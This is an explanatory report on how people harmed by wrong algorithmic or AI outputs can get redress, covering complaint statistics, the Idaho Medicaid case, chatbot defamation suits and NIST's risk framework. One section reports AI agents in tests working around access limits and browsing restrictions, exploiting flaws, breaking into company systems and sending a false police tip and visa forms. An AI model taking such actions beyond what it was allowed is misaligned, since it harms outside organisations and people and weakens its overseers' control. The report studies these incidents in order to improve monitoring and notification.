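Suppose Joan's agency flags people with common surnames because they file 1.5 times their expected share of complaints. If they are at most 25% more likely than average to complain when harmed, their risk of harm is at least 1.2 times the average (1.5 / 1.25). If they could be 50% more likely to complain, their risk may be no higher than average. The agency can't learn how likely they are to complain from the complaints alone, so it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of people it has suspended.

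Under-reporting is a more serious weakness. A group that suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report it will file its expected share of complaints, so the test will miss the harm. Michigan's failure to properly notify the people it accused of fraud could have hidden a group this way. The test also misses faults that harm everyone equally, because no group stands out, and it takes longer to detect harm to a small group than to a large one. Random audits are still necessary in all these cases.

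False reports can make a problem look larger than it is. With assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed people report, the researchers can estimate the share of a group that suffered harm:

share harmed = (*k* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *k* is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population, and *t* and *f* are the reporting rates of its harmed and unharmed members, each as a multiple of the population's average. In the paper's example, *k* is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, so half the group suffered harm. If *f* were 1.4, the estimate would fall to 17%. The formula is therefore more useful for testing assumptions than for deciding how much money to set aside.

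An organised campaign could also distort the results. Suppose a database has 100 honest complaints, 20 of them from a group that makes up 20% of claimants. If 50 people then file false complaints as members of that group, the group's share of complaints rises to 47%. The agency can make this harder by asking for a claim number and checking a sample of complaints. It should treat a flag as a reason to audit cases, because the test cannot show which individuals are owed money.

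### How institutions respond

Evidence of a pattern does not oblige anyone to act on it. The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied show what can happen next. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, two earlier academic collections and the news, and found 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed anything new. They sorted the institutions' responses into six kinds:

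| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because employers make the hiring decisions. A court rejected this |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some disabled people had gained home-care hours under a new algorithm, although nearly half had lost a substantial number |
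| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a company based in New York, and lost |
| Justifying the algorithm | Arkansas called its system "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding little or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system |

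Some of these responses can be legitimate. An organisation may be right that a human made the mistake, as Pi and colleagues accept. But even a defence that fails in court can mean years of work for the people affected.

Pi and colleagues also identified five factors that influenced the outcome: whether people could show a concrete harm and trace it to someone, whether they built a visible coalition, what compliance would cost the institution, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem. In their view, strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. A well-supported campaign may achieve little if no court or regulator can enforce its demands.

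This is a reasonable interpretation, but the study cannot show how much each factor matters. The researchers derived the factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain, and they had no other cases to test them on. The sample also leaves out quiet settlements, so the results are a useful guide to what an institution might do but weak evidence of how often challenges succeed.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

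The longest of these disputes over a benefits system concerns Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities. The programme pays for care that lets about 3,600 people live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor visits each person every year and records their needs on a form of about six pages. Software then converts the answers into a budget. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

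In July 2011, Idaho sent notices that cut people's budgets, in some cases by more than half, according to Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula. Participants sued in January 2012, and Judge B. Lynn Winmill stopped the cuts for the plaintiffs because the notices did not explain the cuts well enough for anyone to challenge them.

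#### From a few plaintiffs to everyone

In 2013 the plaintiffs asked to represent all the participants. Only 10% to 15% of participants appealed their budgets, and most would probably have needed a court-appointed guardian to sue alone. The state objected that some people had not lost money and others were satisfied with what they had. Winmill answered in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) that all participants had an interest in fair notice and a fair hearing. He certified the class and extended the protection to everyone in it. Judge Milan Smith upheld that extension for a federal appeals court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

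The plaintiffs' decision to challenge the procedure was important because the court could rule once, for everyone, on a common claim about notices, appeals and the formula. If they had asked the court to work out the correct budget for each of 3,600 people, the state could have argued that every case was different.

#### What the plaintiffs learned about the formula

Access to the state's records revealed how it had built the software. The state began with 3,512 participants' records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and lost many more because identification numbers did not match or information was missing. One record gave a budget of $24 million. The final formula used 733 records, about one in five of the original records. The state knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people were getting too little.

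The state had abolished a human review that raised 62% of the budgets staff reconsidered. The state estimated that the software gave up to 15% of all participants an inadequate budget. Both figures could be right, because people with low budgets had more reason to request a review. People could still appeal, but the hearing officer had no power to change a budget. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Winmill found serious problems with the software's reliability and ruled that the software and the notices violated the participants' constitutional right to a fair process.

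#### The settlement and the missing replacement

The state then agreed to design a new budget system with help from participants. Until it was ready, each person would keep the highest budget they had received since July 2011, and the state would pay trained helpers to assist with appeals, as the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains. These interim terms have been the most valuable part of the settlement. They are less useful to later participants, who have no earlier budget to fall back on.

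The state hoped to finish by 2019 but missed that date, and then missed a court deadline of June 2022. A working group that included disability organisations and the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped select a commercial assessment tool, but the tool's publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023 the court ruled that they needed access to it for their appeals. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. Nobody seems to have asked about the manual when choosing the tool, and a contract clause on disclosure might have avoided the problem.

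Judge Winmill held the department in contempt of court in the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025). He accepted that it had made serious efforts but found that it had delayed the new system without asking him for more time. He ordered it to pay for one year of monitoring by the plaintiffs' lawyers. He refused to change the interim rules and wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

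A department document, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), describes the project as "back to square one". It also gives lawmakers the option of withdrawing money set aside in 2022 to improve services under the settlement. The lawsuit protected people's budgets, but Idaho still had no replacement for the faulty software fourteen years after the suit began.

### Why the A-level algorithm went quickly

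In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to help set grades for A-levels, the exams that many students need for university. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, and the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments the same year.

Pi and colleagues attribute this speed to an immediate harm, a clear link to one decision and a cheap alternative. The students also received their results together, so they could compare them and protest at once. In Idaho, people received their budgets individually, and many needed help to challenge them. The state could have returned to the old budgets, but permanently restoring the ones it had cut would have cost more money.

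The comparison suggests that an organisation should have a workable alternative ready before it launches a system. Joan's agency could do this by keeping enough trained caseworkers to decide claims without the score. It could then withdraw the software within days, although it would still have to find and repay the people it had already suspended.

### What each collective route can obtain

| Route | Payment to people harmed | System-level correction | Main weakness |
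|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | Yes, by judgment or settlement | Yes, by court order or settlement | Slow, and hard to enforce when reform is complicated |
| EU representative action | Yes, including refunds and compensation | Yes, by an order to stop an unlawful practice | Covers only consumers and certain laws |
| Organisation's complaint to a regulator | Only if the regulator can and does seek it | Yes, if the regulator has the power | The regulator may decline to act, and fines usually go to the state |
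| Community seat in governance | No | Depends on the powers of the seat | Advice is easy to ignore |

A class action can obtain the widest range of remedies, but payment and reform raise different legal problems. Idaho's plaintiffs used a type of class action meant for orders that apply to everyone, so they did not need to show that each person had lost money. Plaintiffs seeking damages often have to deal with differences between individual losses. A settlement can avoid this with a standard payment, as Robodebt's did for people who chose a fixed sum. Joan's fellow claimants might therefore ask first for an order to stop automatic suspensions, and then for repayment of the sums in the agency's records.

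The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets organisations approved by a member state, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of consumers. They can seek an order to stop a practice without proving that any particular consumer suffered a loss. The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act. It applies to claims against traders, so it could help borrowers wrongly rejected by a bank's software but would probably not help someone in Joan's position against a public benefits agency.

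Complaining to a regulator costs an organisation much less than suing, and the regulator may be able to demand records that the organisation cannot get. In the iTutorGroup case, a regulator also won money for the people harmed. But a regulator cannot always enforce its orders. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

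Taking part in governance gives affected people a say before harm occurs. The court in Idaho appointed a special master, an independent expert who helps carry out the settlement, and required her to consult people who use the services. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), one group of them asked her to tour the state, communicate in accessible ways and set up a working group that included people with disabilities, and she agreed. Such consultation can improve the next system's design, but it does not give participants a veto.

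The earlier working group helped to choose a tool whose manual participants could not see, which shows that a seat is not enough if members lack the right information. A claimants' panel at Joan's agency would need the test results, the contract terms and the pooled complaints before each major decision. The panel could not repay Joan, but if it had the power to order an audit, it could force the agency to look for other people whose files contain the same fault.

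## What changes when the wrong output comes from a chatbot or an AI agent?

Joan Hartley's agency can correct her record because the stranger's wages are recorded in one place, under her name. Suppose instead that a letting company offers landlords a chatbot built on a rented language model, and the chatbot tells a landlord that Joan has a conviction for benefit fraud. She has no such conviction, but neither the letting company nor the model's provider holds a file on her that contains the mistake.

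A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the provider adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The weights that produce a false sentence about Joan also help to produce sentences about other people, so nobody can delete the false sentence as they would delete a line in a database. The sentence may not have been in the training data, since the model could have combined her name with the usual wording of a court report.

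In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper traces many such errors to rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model with only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to admit more often that it doesn't know. Most private people appear rarely in public text, so models are more likely to make this kind of error about them than about celebrities.

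Because a chatbot's answers vary, the person affected may not be able to reproduce the error. Suppose one answer in 50 about Joan mentions the invented conviction. If she tests the chatbot ten times, there is an 82% chance that she will not see it. If landlords ask about her 5,000 times, about 100 answers will include it. Checking a repair also takes many tests. The provider would need about 300 answers in a row without the error to be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen below 1%, and that would cover only one way of asking the question.

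Meanwhile, the landlord may have forwarded the answer to a colleague. Hopkins and colleagues describe how false content can also reach search results and the training data of other models, which then repeat it. Correcting the original model does not remove these copies.

### What the available fixes achieve

The quickest fix is an output filter, which checks an answer before the user sees it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when they asked about certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT wrongly described him as having gone to prison for bribery. A filter like this blocks every true statement about the person as well as the false one, and it affects everyone who shares the name. That would be a poor result for Joan, whose troubles began with another Joan Hartley. The filter can also miss a question that describes her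 without naming her.

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to work from when it answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval. The tools gave false or misleadingly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, though the tests date from 2024 and current products may do better. Retrieval also depends on somebody having published a reliable document, and there is unlikely to be a web page confirming that Joan has no convictions.

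Model editing changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that it worked 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier work. Much of the gap arose because earlier tests fed the model parts of the correct answer as it wrote. Performance collapsed after about 1,000 successive edits, a serious limit for a provider with millions of users.

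Unlearning trains a model to stop producing particular content. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Storing the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. The training had apparently hidden much of the knowledge without removing it. A provider that tests only the full-precision version could therefore tell Joan that the problem is fixed while a cheaper version still repeats the claim.

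Retraining the model on cleaned data is the most thorough fix, but it is far too expensive to do for each complaint. It also wouldn't guarantee a correct answer if the model had made up the conviction because of a gap in its training data, since there would be no false document to remove.

| Fix | Who can apply it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Provider or deployer | The false association, which other questions may bring out |
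| Retrieval | Provider or deployer | Errors when documents are missing or the model misreads them |
| Model editing | Whoever controls the weights | The old claim under different wording, and damage to other answers |
| Unlearning | Whoever controls the weights | Hidden knowledge that later changes can restore |
| Retraining | Usually only the provider | Invented claims that no document caused |
| Withdrawing the feature | Whoever runs it | Copies that people have already read or shared |

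Companies sometimes withdraw a feature. The AI Incident Database records that in December 2024 Apple's notification summaries falsely attributed to BBC News a report that Luigi Mangione, who was awaiting trial over the killing of an insurance executive, had killed himself. According to the database, Apple reportedly disabled the summaries on 16 January 2025, about five weeks later. This meant the BBC did not have to find out why the software had misread its headline, but it could not help readers who had already seen the false alert.

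The best fix for an affected person is likely to combine an immediate filter on the specific claim, retrieval where good sources exist, and repeated testing across different wordings and model versions. None of these measures compensates people who have already acted on a false answer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Compensation can be fairly simple when the victim is a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

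Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused. One of its staff later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, and that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the first argument treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

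In February 2024, Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information to a customer who would rely on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may well have been an older system with scripted answers, but the tribunal's reasoning depended on who ran the website, so it would apply equally to a language model. Moffatt had unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the advice, a receipt, and a published fare from which to calculate the loss. Recovering less than the price of the tickets still took about fifteen months. The tribunal could award the money without anyone repairing the chatbot, so payment is a more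 dependable remedy than correction when the technical fault is hard to find.

### False statements about people who never asked

Joan is in a weaker position than Moffatt because the chatbot's output about her went to somebody else. She bought nothing from the letting company and has no screenshot. Her most obvious claim would be for defamation, which requires a false statement that reached another person and could damage her reputation.

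In *Walters v. OpenAI*, this claim failed. In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for several independent reasons. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make mistakes and had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that its conduct met the stricter standard of fault required when a public figure sues. He also conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked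 OpenAI for a correction.

The ruling comes from a trial court, and its facts were about as favourable to a provider as possible, since the only reader doubted the output and it caused no loss. The case would be different if a landlord rejected Joan because of a chatbot's output and didn't tell her, but she would still have to find out why he rejected her and prove what the chatbot had written.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The company says an overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices, when he had sued other solar firms. It also says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it seeks at least $110 million. Google has said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it acted quickly once it learned of the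 problem.

The two sides first argued over whether a state or a federal court should hear the case, and no court had ruled on the defamation claim by the end of 2025. The facts are less favorable to Google than those in *Walters* were to OpenAI, because people searching for a contractor may never have chosen to consult a chatbot, and the plaintiff can point to particular lost sales. The plaintiff will still have to show that the overview caused those losses.

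In Europe, the privacy group noyb has relied on the legal duty to keep personal data accurate, which does not depend on proving lost income. Its first complaint, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by blocking other information as well.

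noyb filed the second complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the information.

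Neither complaint had led to a published decision by the end of 2025. Both raise the question of whether a provider must remove whatever caused a false answer or only give an accurate one now. The research on unlearning suggests that removing the cause would be hard, and that verifying the removal would be harder. For Holmen, a reasonable minimum would be repeated tests showing that the claim no longer appears, including when web search is off.

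### When the deployer cannot change the model

Hopkins and colleagues test a remedy by whether the necessary parties agree to it and whether it is achievable in practice. These tests explain why Joan could have everyone's sympathy but get no correction. The letting company might agree to a correction immediately, but it rents the model and cannot change the weights. The provider can, but it has no contract with Joan and may see little reason to spend money on her.

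The letting company can still filter its own chatbot, but the chatbots of every other company using the same model can repeat the claim, and none of those companies knows to check for it. Hopkins and colleagues warn that large providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility, so the deployer carries the legal risk of a fault it cannot fix.

In the hospital example from Hopkins and colleagues, a firm that supplies both the voice-to-text software and the sepsis model can find the harmful update by running different versions side by side. If separate firms supply them, perhaps nobody can make that comparison. Hopkins and colleagues still consider a discount or refund achievable under every market arrangement.

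That last finding is less encouraging for third parties than it looks, because the analysis groups patients with hospitals, and a discount on the software goes to the hospital. Neither patients nor Joan have a subscription to cancel. The study is also conceptual, with no interviews or real disputes, so it identifies obstacles to claims but doesn't show how often they cause claims to fail.

The letting company can offer some remedies without the provider. Its chat logs should show which landlords received the false answer, so it can send each of them a correction. It can also pay Joan for any loss the answer caused, then try to recover the money from the provider. To get the model itself fixed, Joan needs either a contract that obliges the provider to act on complaints the company passes on, or a law that gives her a direct claim against the provider, such as one on product liability or data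 accuracy.

### Agents that act on other people's systems

A chatbot's false statement does harm when somebody believes it. An AI agent can browse websites, fill in forms and run commands, so it can affect an organisation that has never heard of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases involving the company's Claude models. During tests and internal work, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

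In the best-documented case, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. On the night of 18 July, it reached a police page about the murder and submitted the tip. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" on a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the model left the name and contact fields blank.

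The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. The police have not explained why, so it is unclear whether their system would catch the next tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police say they learned of it on 7 October. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October.

The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

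By the police's dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice, and for the first 72 Anthropic did not know about the tip. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the wait by only about a week. To shorten it further, a company has to monitor what its agents send to outsiders while the agents are running.

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes a second case, in which Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a government website when it should not have. They reached the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

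Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company thinks the false tip was only example content and the model was not trying to mislead anyone. That explanation matters for training the next model, but detectives who followed up the tip would have wasted the same amount of time whatever the model intended.

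#### Searching for the people affected

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also built software that blocked all of the disclosed actions in the company's tests. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software will handle actions nobody has seen yet.

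In July 2026, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real companies during security tests. This search for victims was, in effect, a lookback review. An outside testing firm had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the break-ins until that week.

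That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. All the affected parties have since been notified.

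Finding four known cases again is a useful check, but it is little evidence that the search would find cases of a different kind. When the company published these results on 9 September, the false tip was already seven weeks old and still undiscovered. The tip may have been outside the records the company searched, or it may have looked harmless compared with a break-in. A search for harm to third parties therefore needs to cover both hacking and ordinary actions, such as sending forms and messages.

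Responsibility is less clear when one organisation builds the agent and another runs it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and some of the usual safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute chose the test conditions, and Anthropic had trained the model. An outsider should not have to work out how they share the blame before either will answer questions. Whichever organisation holds the logs can notify the people affected, and the two can settle the costs between themselves.

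### What notice and repair an outsider is owed

The usual sequence of complaint, review and remedy depends on the affected person knowing that something has happened. An organisation that receives a false form from an agent may not realise anything is wrong, so whoever ran the agent has to have the duty to start the process by notifying the organisation. The notice should include the exact text or commands the agent sent, the time, and enough detail for the recipient to find the entry. After Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police, they found the tip in their records and confirmed that nobody had acted on it.

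Repair depends on what the recipient did with the false information. If a false tip to the police went to a spam folder, a written statement that a machine invented it may be enough. The police might prefer to keep the tip and label it as false, because a lawyer in a later trial could ask what they had received. If detectives had spent two days on it, the company should pay for their time. If they had questioned a resident of the street, the company would also owe that person a correction and an apology, but only the police could tell the company that he existed. Notice to an organisation must therefore ask it to trace anyone it affected by acting on the false information.

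The main objection is that agents send enormous numbers of harmless requests, so a notice about each would bury the few that matter. A sensible threshold would require notice of false statements to public authorities, claims about identifiable people, entry to systems without permission, and any action that cost the recipient money or took up staff time. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its October report as minimal, but it still notified each government agency involved. That is the right approach because the recipient can often judge the impact better.

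Anthropic withheld the organisations' names from its public disclosures, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Private notice carries much less of that risk, so the company can send it before deciding what to publish. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, and Cross reports that the US government's AI task force called disclosure of unauthorised agent behaviour "not optional".

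Outsiders would depend less on such disclosures if agents identified themselves. The false tip arrived with no name or contact details, so even a suspicious officer could not have contacted the sender. An agent could attach the name of the responsible organisation, an address for complaints and a reference number to every form it submits. An agent that ignores its other instructions might leave these out too, so the software that connects it to the internet should add them automatically.

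## What do voluntary risk frameworks ask organisations to do about wrong outputs?

Joan Hartley's benefits agency must have much of what she needs in place before anything goes wrong, including complete logs, a reviewer who can override a score and an official who can switch the software off. Voluntary risk frameworks are one way to get organisations to prepare. NIST developed one such framework, the AI RMF, over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Because the framework is voluntary, Joan's agency can adopt all, part or none of it.

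### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. *Map* means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect. *Measure* means testing and monitoring the system. *Manage* means deciding what to do about the risks, including how to respond to incidents.

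At Joan's agency, governing would include naming the official responsible for the fraud score. Mapping would include recognising that a wrong score can leave someone unable to pay her rent. Staff would measure the risk by investigating a sample of flags each month, and manage it by pausing suspensions if too many flags proved wrong.

The functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing a result in a sentence or two. A companion *Playbook* suggests actions for achieving these results. NIST stresses that neither document is a checklist and tells organisations they can borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them.

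Eight subcategories apply most directly to wrong outputs. NIST offers questions that organisations can answer in their records, but it does not define what would prove that they achieved a result. The last column therefore gives examples of evidence an auditor could ask Joan's agency for.

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | Lifecycle stage | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | Policies for collecting and using outsiders' feedback about effects on people and society | All stages | A written policy, and complaints traced to decisions |
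| Govern 5.2 | A way to build adjudicated feedback into the system | Design and later updates | A list of upheld complaints and the change each one led to |
| Map 5.2 | Staff and practices for regular engagement about good, bad and unexpected effects | Planning onwards | Named staff, a budget and minutes of meetings with claimants |
| Measure 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, with the results used to evaluate the system | Operation | Appeal counts, causes and results, reported alongside accuracy |
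| Manage 2.4 | The means and assigned responsibility to bypass or switch off a system that is not working as intended | Operation to retirement | A shutdown threshold, the name of the person who can act and the record of a drill |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan that includes user input, appeal and override, incident response and recovery | Operation to retirement | The plan, with dated examples of appeals and overrides |
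| Manage 4.2 | Measurable improvements in updates, with regular engagement | Each update | Error rates before and after each change |
| Manage 4.3 | Telling affected communities and others about errors, and tracking the response | After an error | An error log and copies of the notices |

### Feedback from outsiders

The Playbook often treats recourse as a way of collecting feedback. Under Govern 5.1, NIST's *Govern* chapter suggests policies that could include "recourse mechanisms for faulty AI system outputs", along with bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws) and research on how people use the system. NIST's chapter on measurement repeats the list as a set of ways to track risks that are hard to measure.

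In both places, recourse is mainly a source of information for the organisation. The agency would learn something about its record matching from Joan's complaint whether or not she got her $1,800 back. The Playbook's clearest suggestion about recourse for its own sake is outside the entries on feedback and appeals. Under Govern 1.5, which concerns monitoring and periodic review, NIST suggests giving affected individuals and communities a way to contest "problematic AI system outcomes" and letting people opt out.

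Under Govern 5.2, the feedback that reaches the system's designers should be "adjudicated", which presumably means someone has first decided whether it is right. This is sensible because complaints can be mistaken or part of an organised campaign. But NIST does not say who should decide, so it could be the team that built the system. Most of the suggested actions for this subcategory concern risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept.

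It is also unclear whether Joan's feedback counts. Govern 5.2, Map 5.2 and Manage 4.1 all refer to "relevant AI actors". In its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST adopts the OECD's definition, which covers those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, and Joan does not. Elsewhere NIST writes of AI actors "including affected communities", so it probably means to include her, but an agency that preferred to consult only its caseworkers and its supplier could cite the definition.

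NIST recommends that engagement begin when an organisation commissions a system and continue until it retires the system. It also warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people without giving them real influence, and suggests being open about the purpose of the consultation. Records of engagement are weak evidence of influence. Idaho's working group on care budgets would probably have satisfied an auditor checking Map 5.2, yet it helped choose the tool with the undisclosed manual.

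### Appeals and overrides

Measure 3.3 comes closest to redress because it expressly covers appeals. The Playbook suggests that organisations sort appeals by type and analyse how often people appeal and what the outcomes are. It also suggests measuring how well error reporting works and how many people know they can give feedback.

Suppose Joan's agency suspends payments to 2,000 people in a year, 150 of them appeal, and reviewers restore payments to 90. The agency can learn little about the cause from the 60% success rate. If staff sort the 90 cases and find that 60 involved a stranger's wages, 20 late documents and 10 a misapplied rule, the agency knows to look at the wage errors first.

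The suggestion about awareness is just as useful. If a survey found that 70% of the 1,850 people who did not appeal did not know they could, about 1,300 people would have had no real chance to object. The agency could not then treat the small number of appeals as a sign that most suspensions were right.

However, the Playbook's suggestion to analyse appeals covers only those from "end users", although Measure 3.3 itself also covers affected communities. The end user of a fraud score is the caseworker, so an agency that followed the Playbook literally could analyse its caseworkers' appeals and leave out Joan's.

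Manage 4.1 makes "appeal and override" part of the monitoring plan. The actions NIST suggests for Manage 4.1 include testing the system after launch, sharing information about errors and responding to reported harm, but none explain how to run an appeal. NIST briefly describes appeal and override under Govern 1.5 as a common process in information technology that lets people flag possible incidents as they happen and has a person decide the outcome.

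NIST also suggests, in the chapter on measurement, tracking how often overrides happen. A low rate could mean that the scores are accurate or that caseworkers are reluctant to disagree with them. To tell which, the agency would need to check a sample of the scores that caseworkers accepted.

Two other suggestions in that chapter bear on how well an appeal works. One is to measure how long the organisation takes to respond to errors, and how good the responses are. The other is to record who will investigate and remedy a concern about the system, and whether that person has the authority to change, limit or stop it. Both would help Joan, but the first sets no time limit, so an agency could take eight months to answer her and still follow it by reporting the delay accurately.

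### Stopping the system and repairing the damage

Manage 2.4 applies to systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". That clearly covers the agency's faulty record matching, but it fits the suspensions less well, because the agency intended to suspend people on a score alone. The Playbook adds reasons to switch a system off, such as risks above the organisation's tolerance or a failure to meet legal requirements, but it lets each organisation set its own tolerance.

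The suggested preparations include backup systems, thresholds for switching a system off, root-cause analysis and criteria for returning a repaired system to use. NIST also suggests preserving materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review. This could make a lookback review possible years later, particularly if the organisation keeps the faulty version of a learned model along with its logs.

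Under Manage 4.2, NIST accepts that the right improvement may be to an organisation's procedures rather than its model. Joan's agency, for example, could require a caseworker to investigate before any suspension. An auditor who looked only for better accuracy figures would miss this change.

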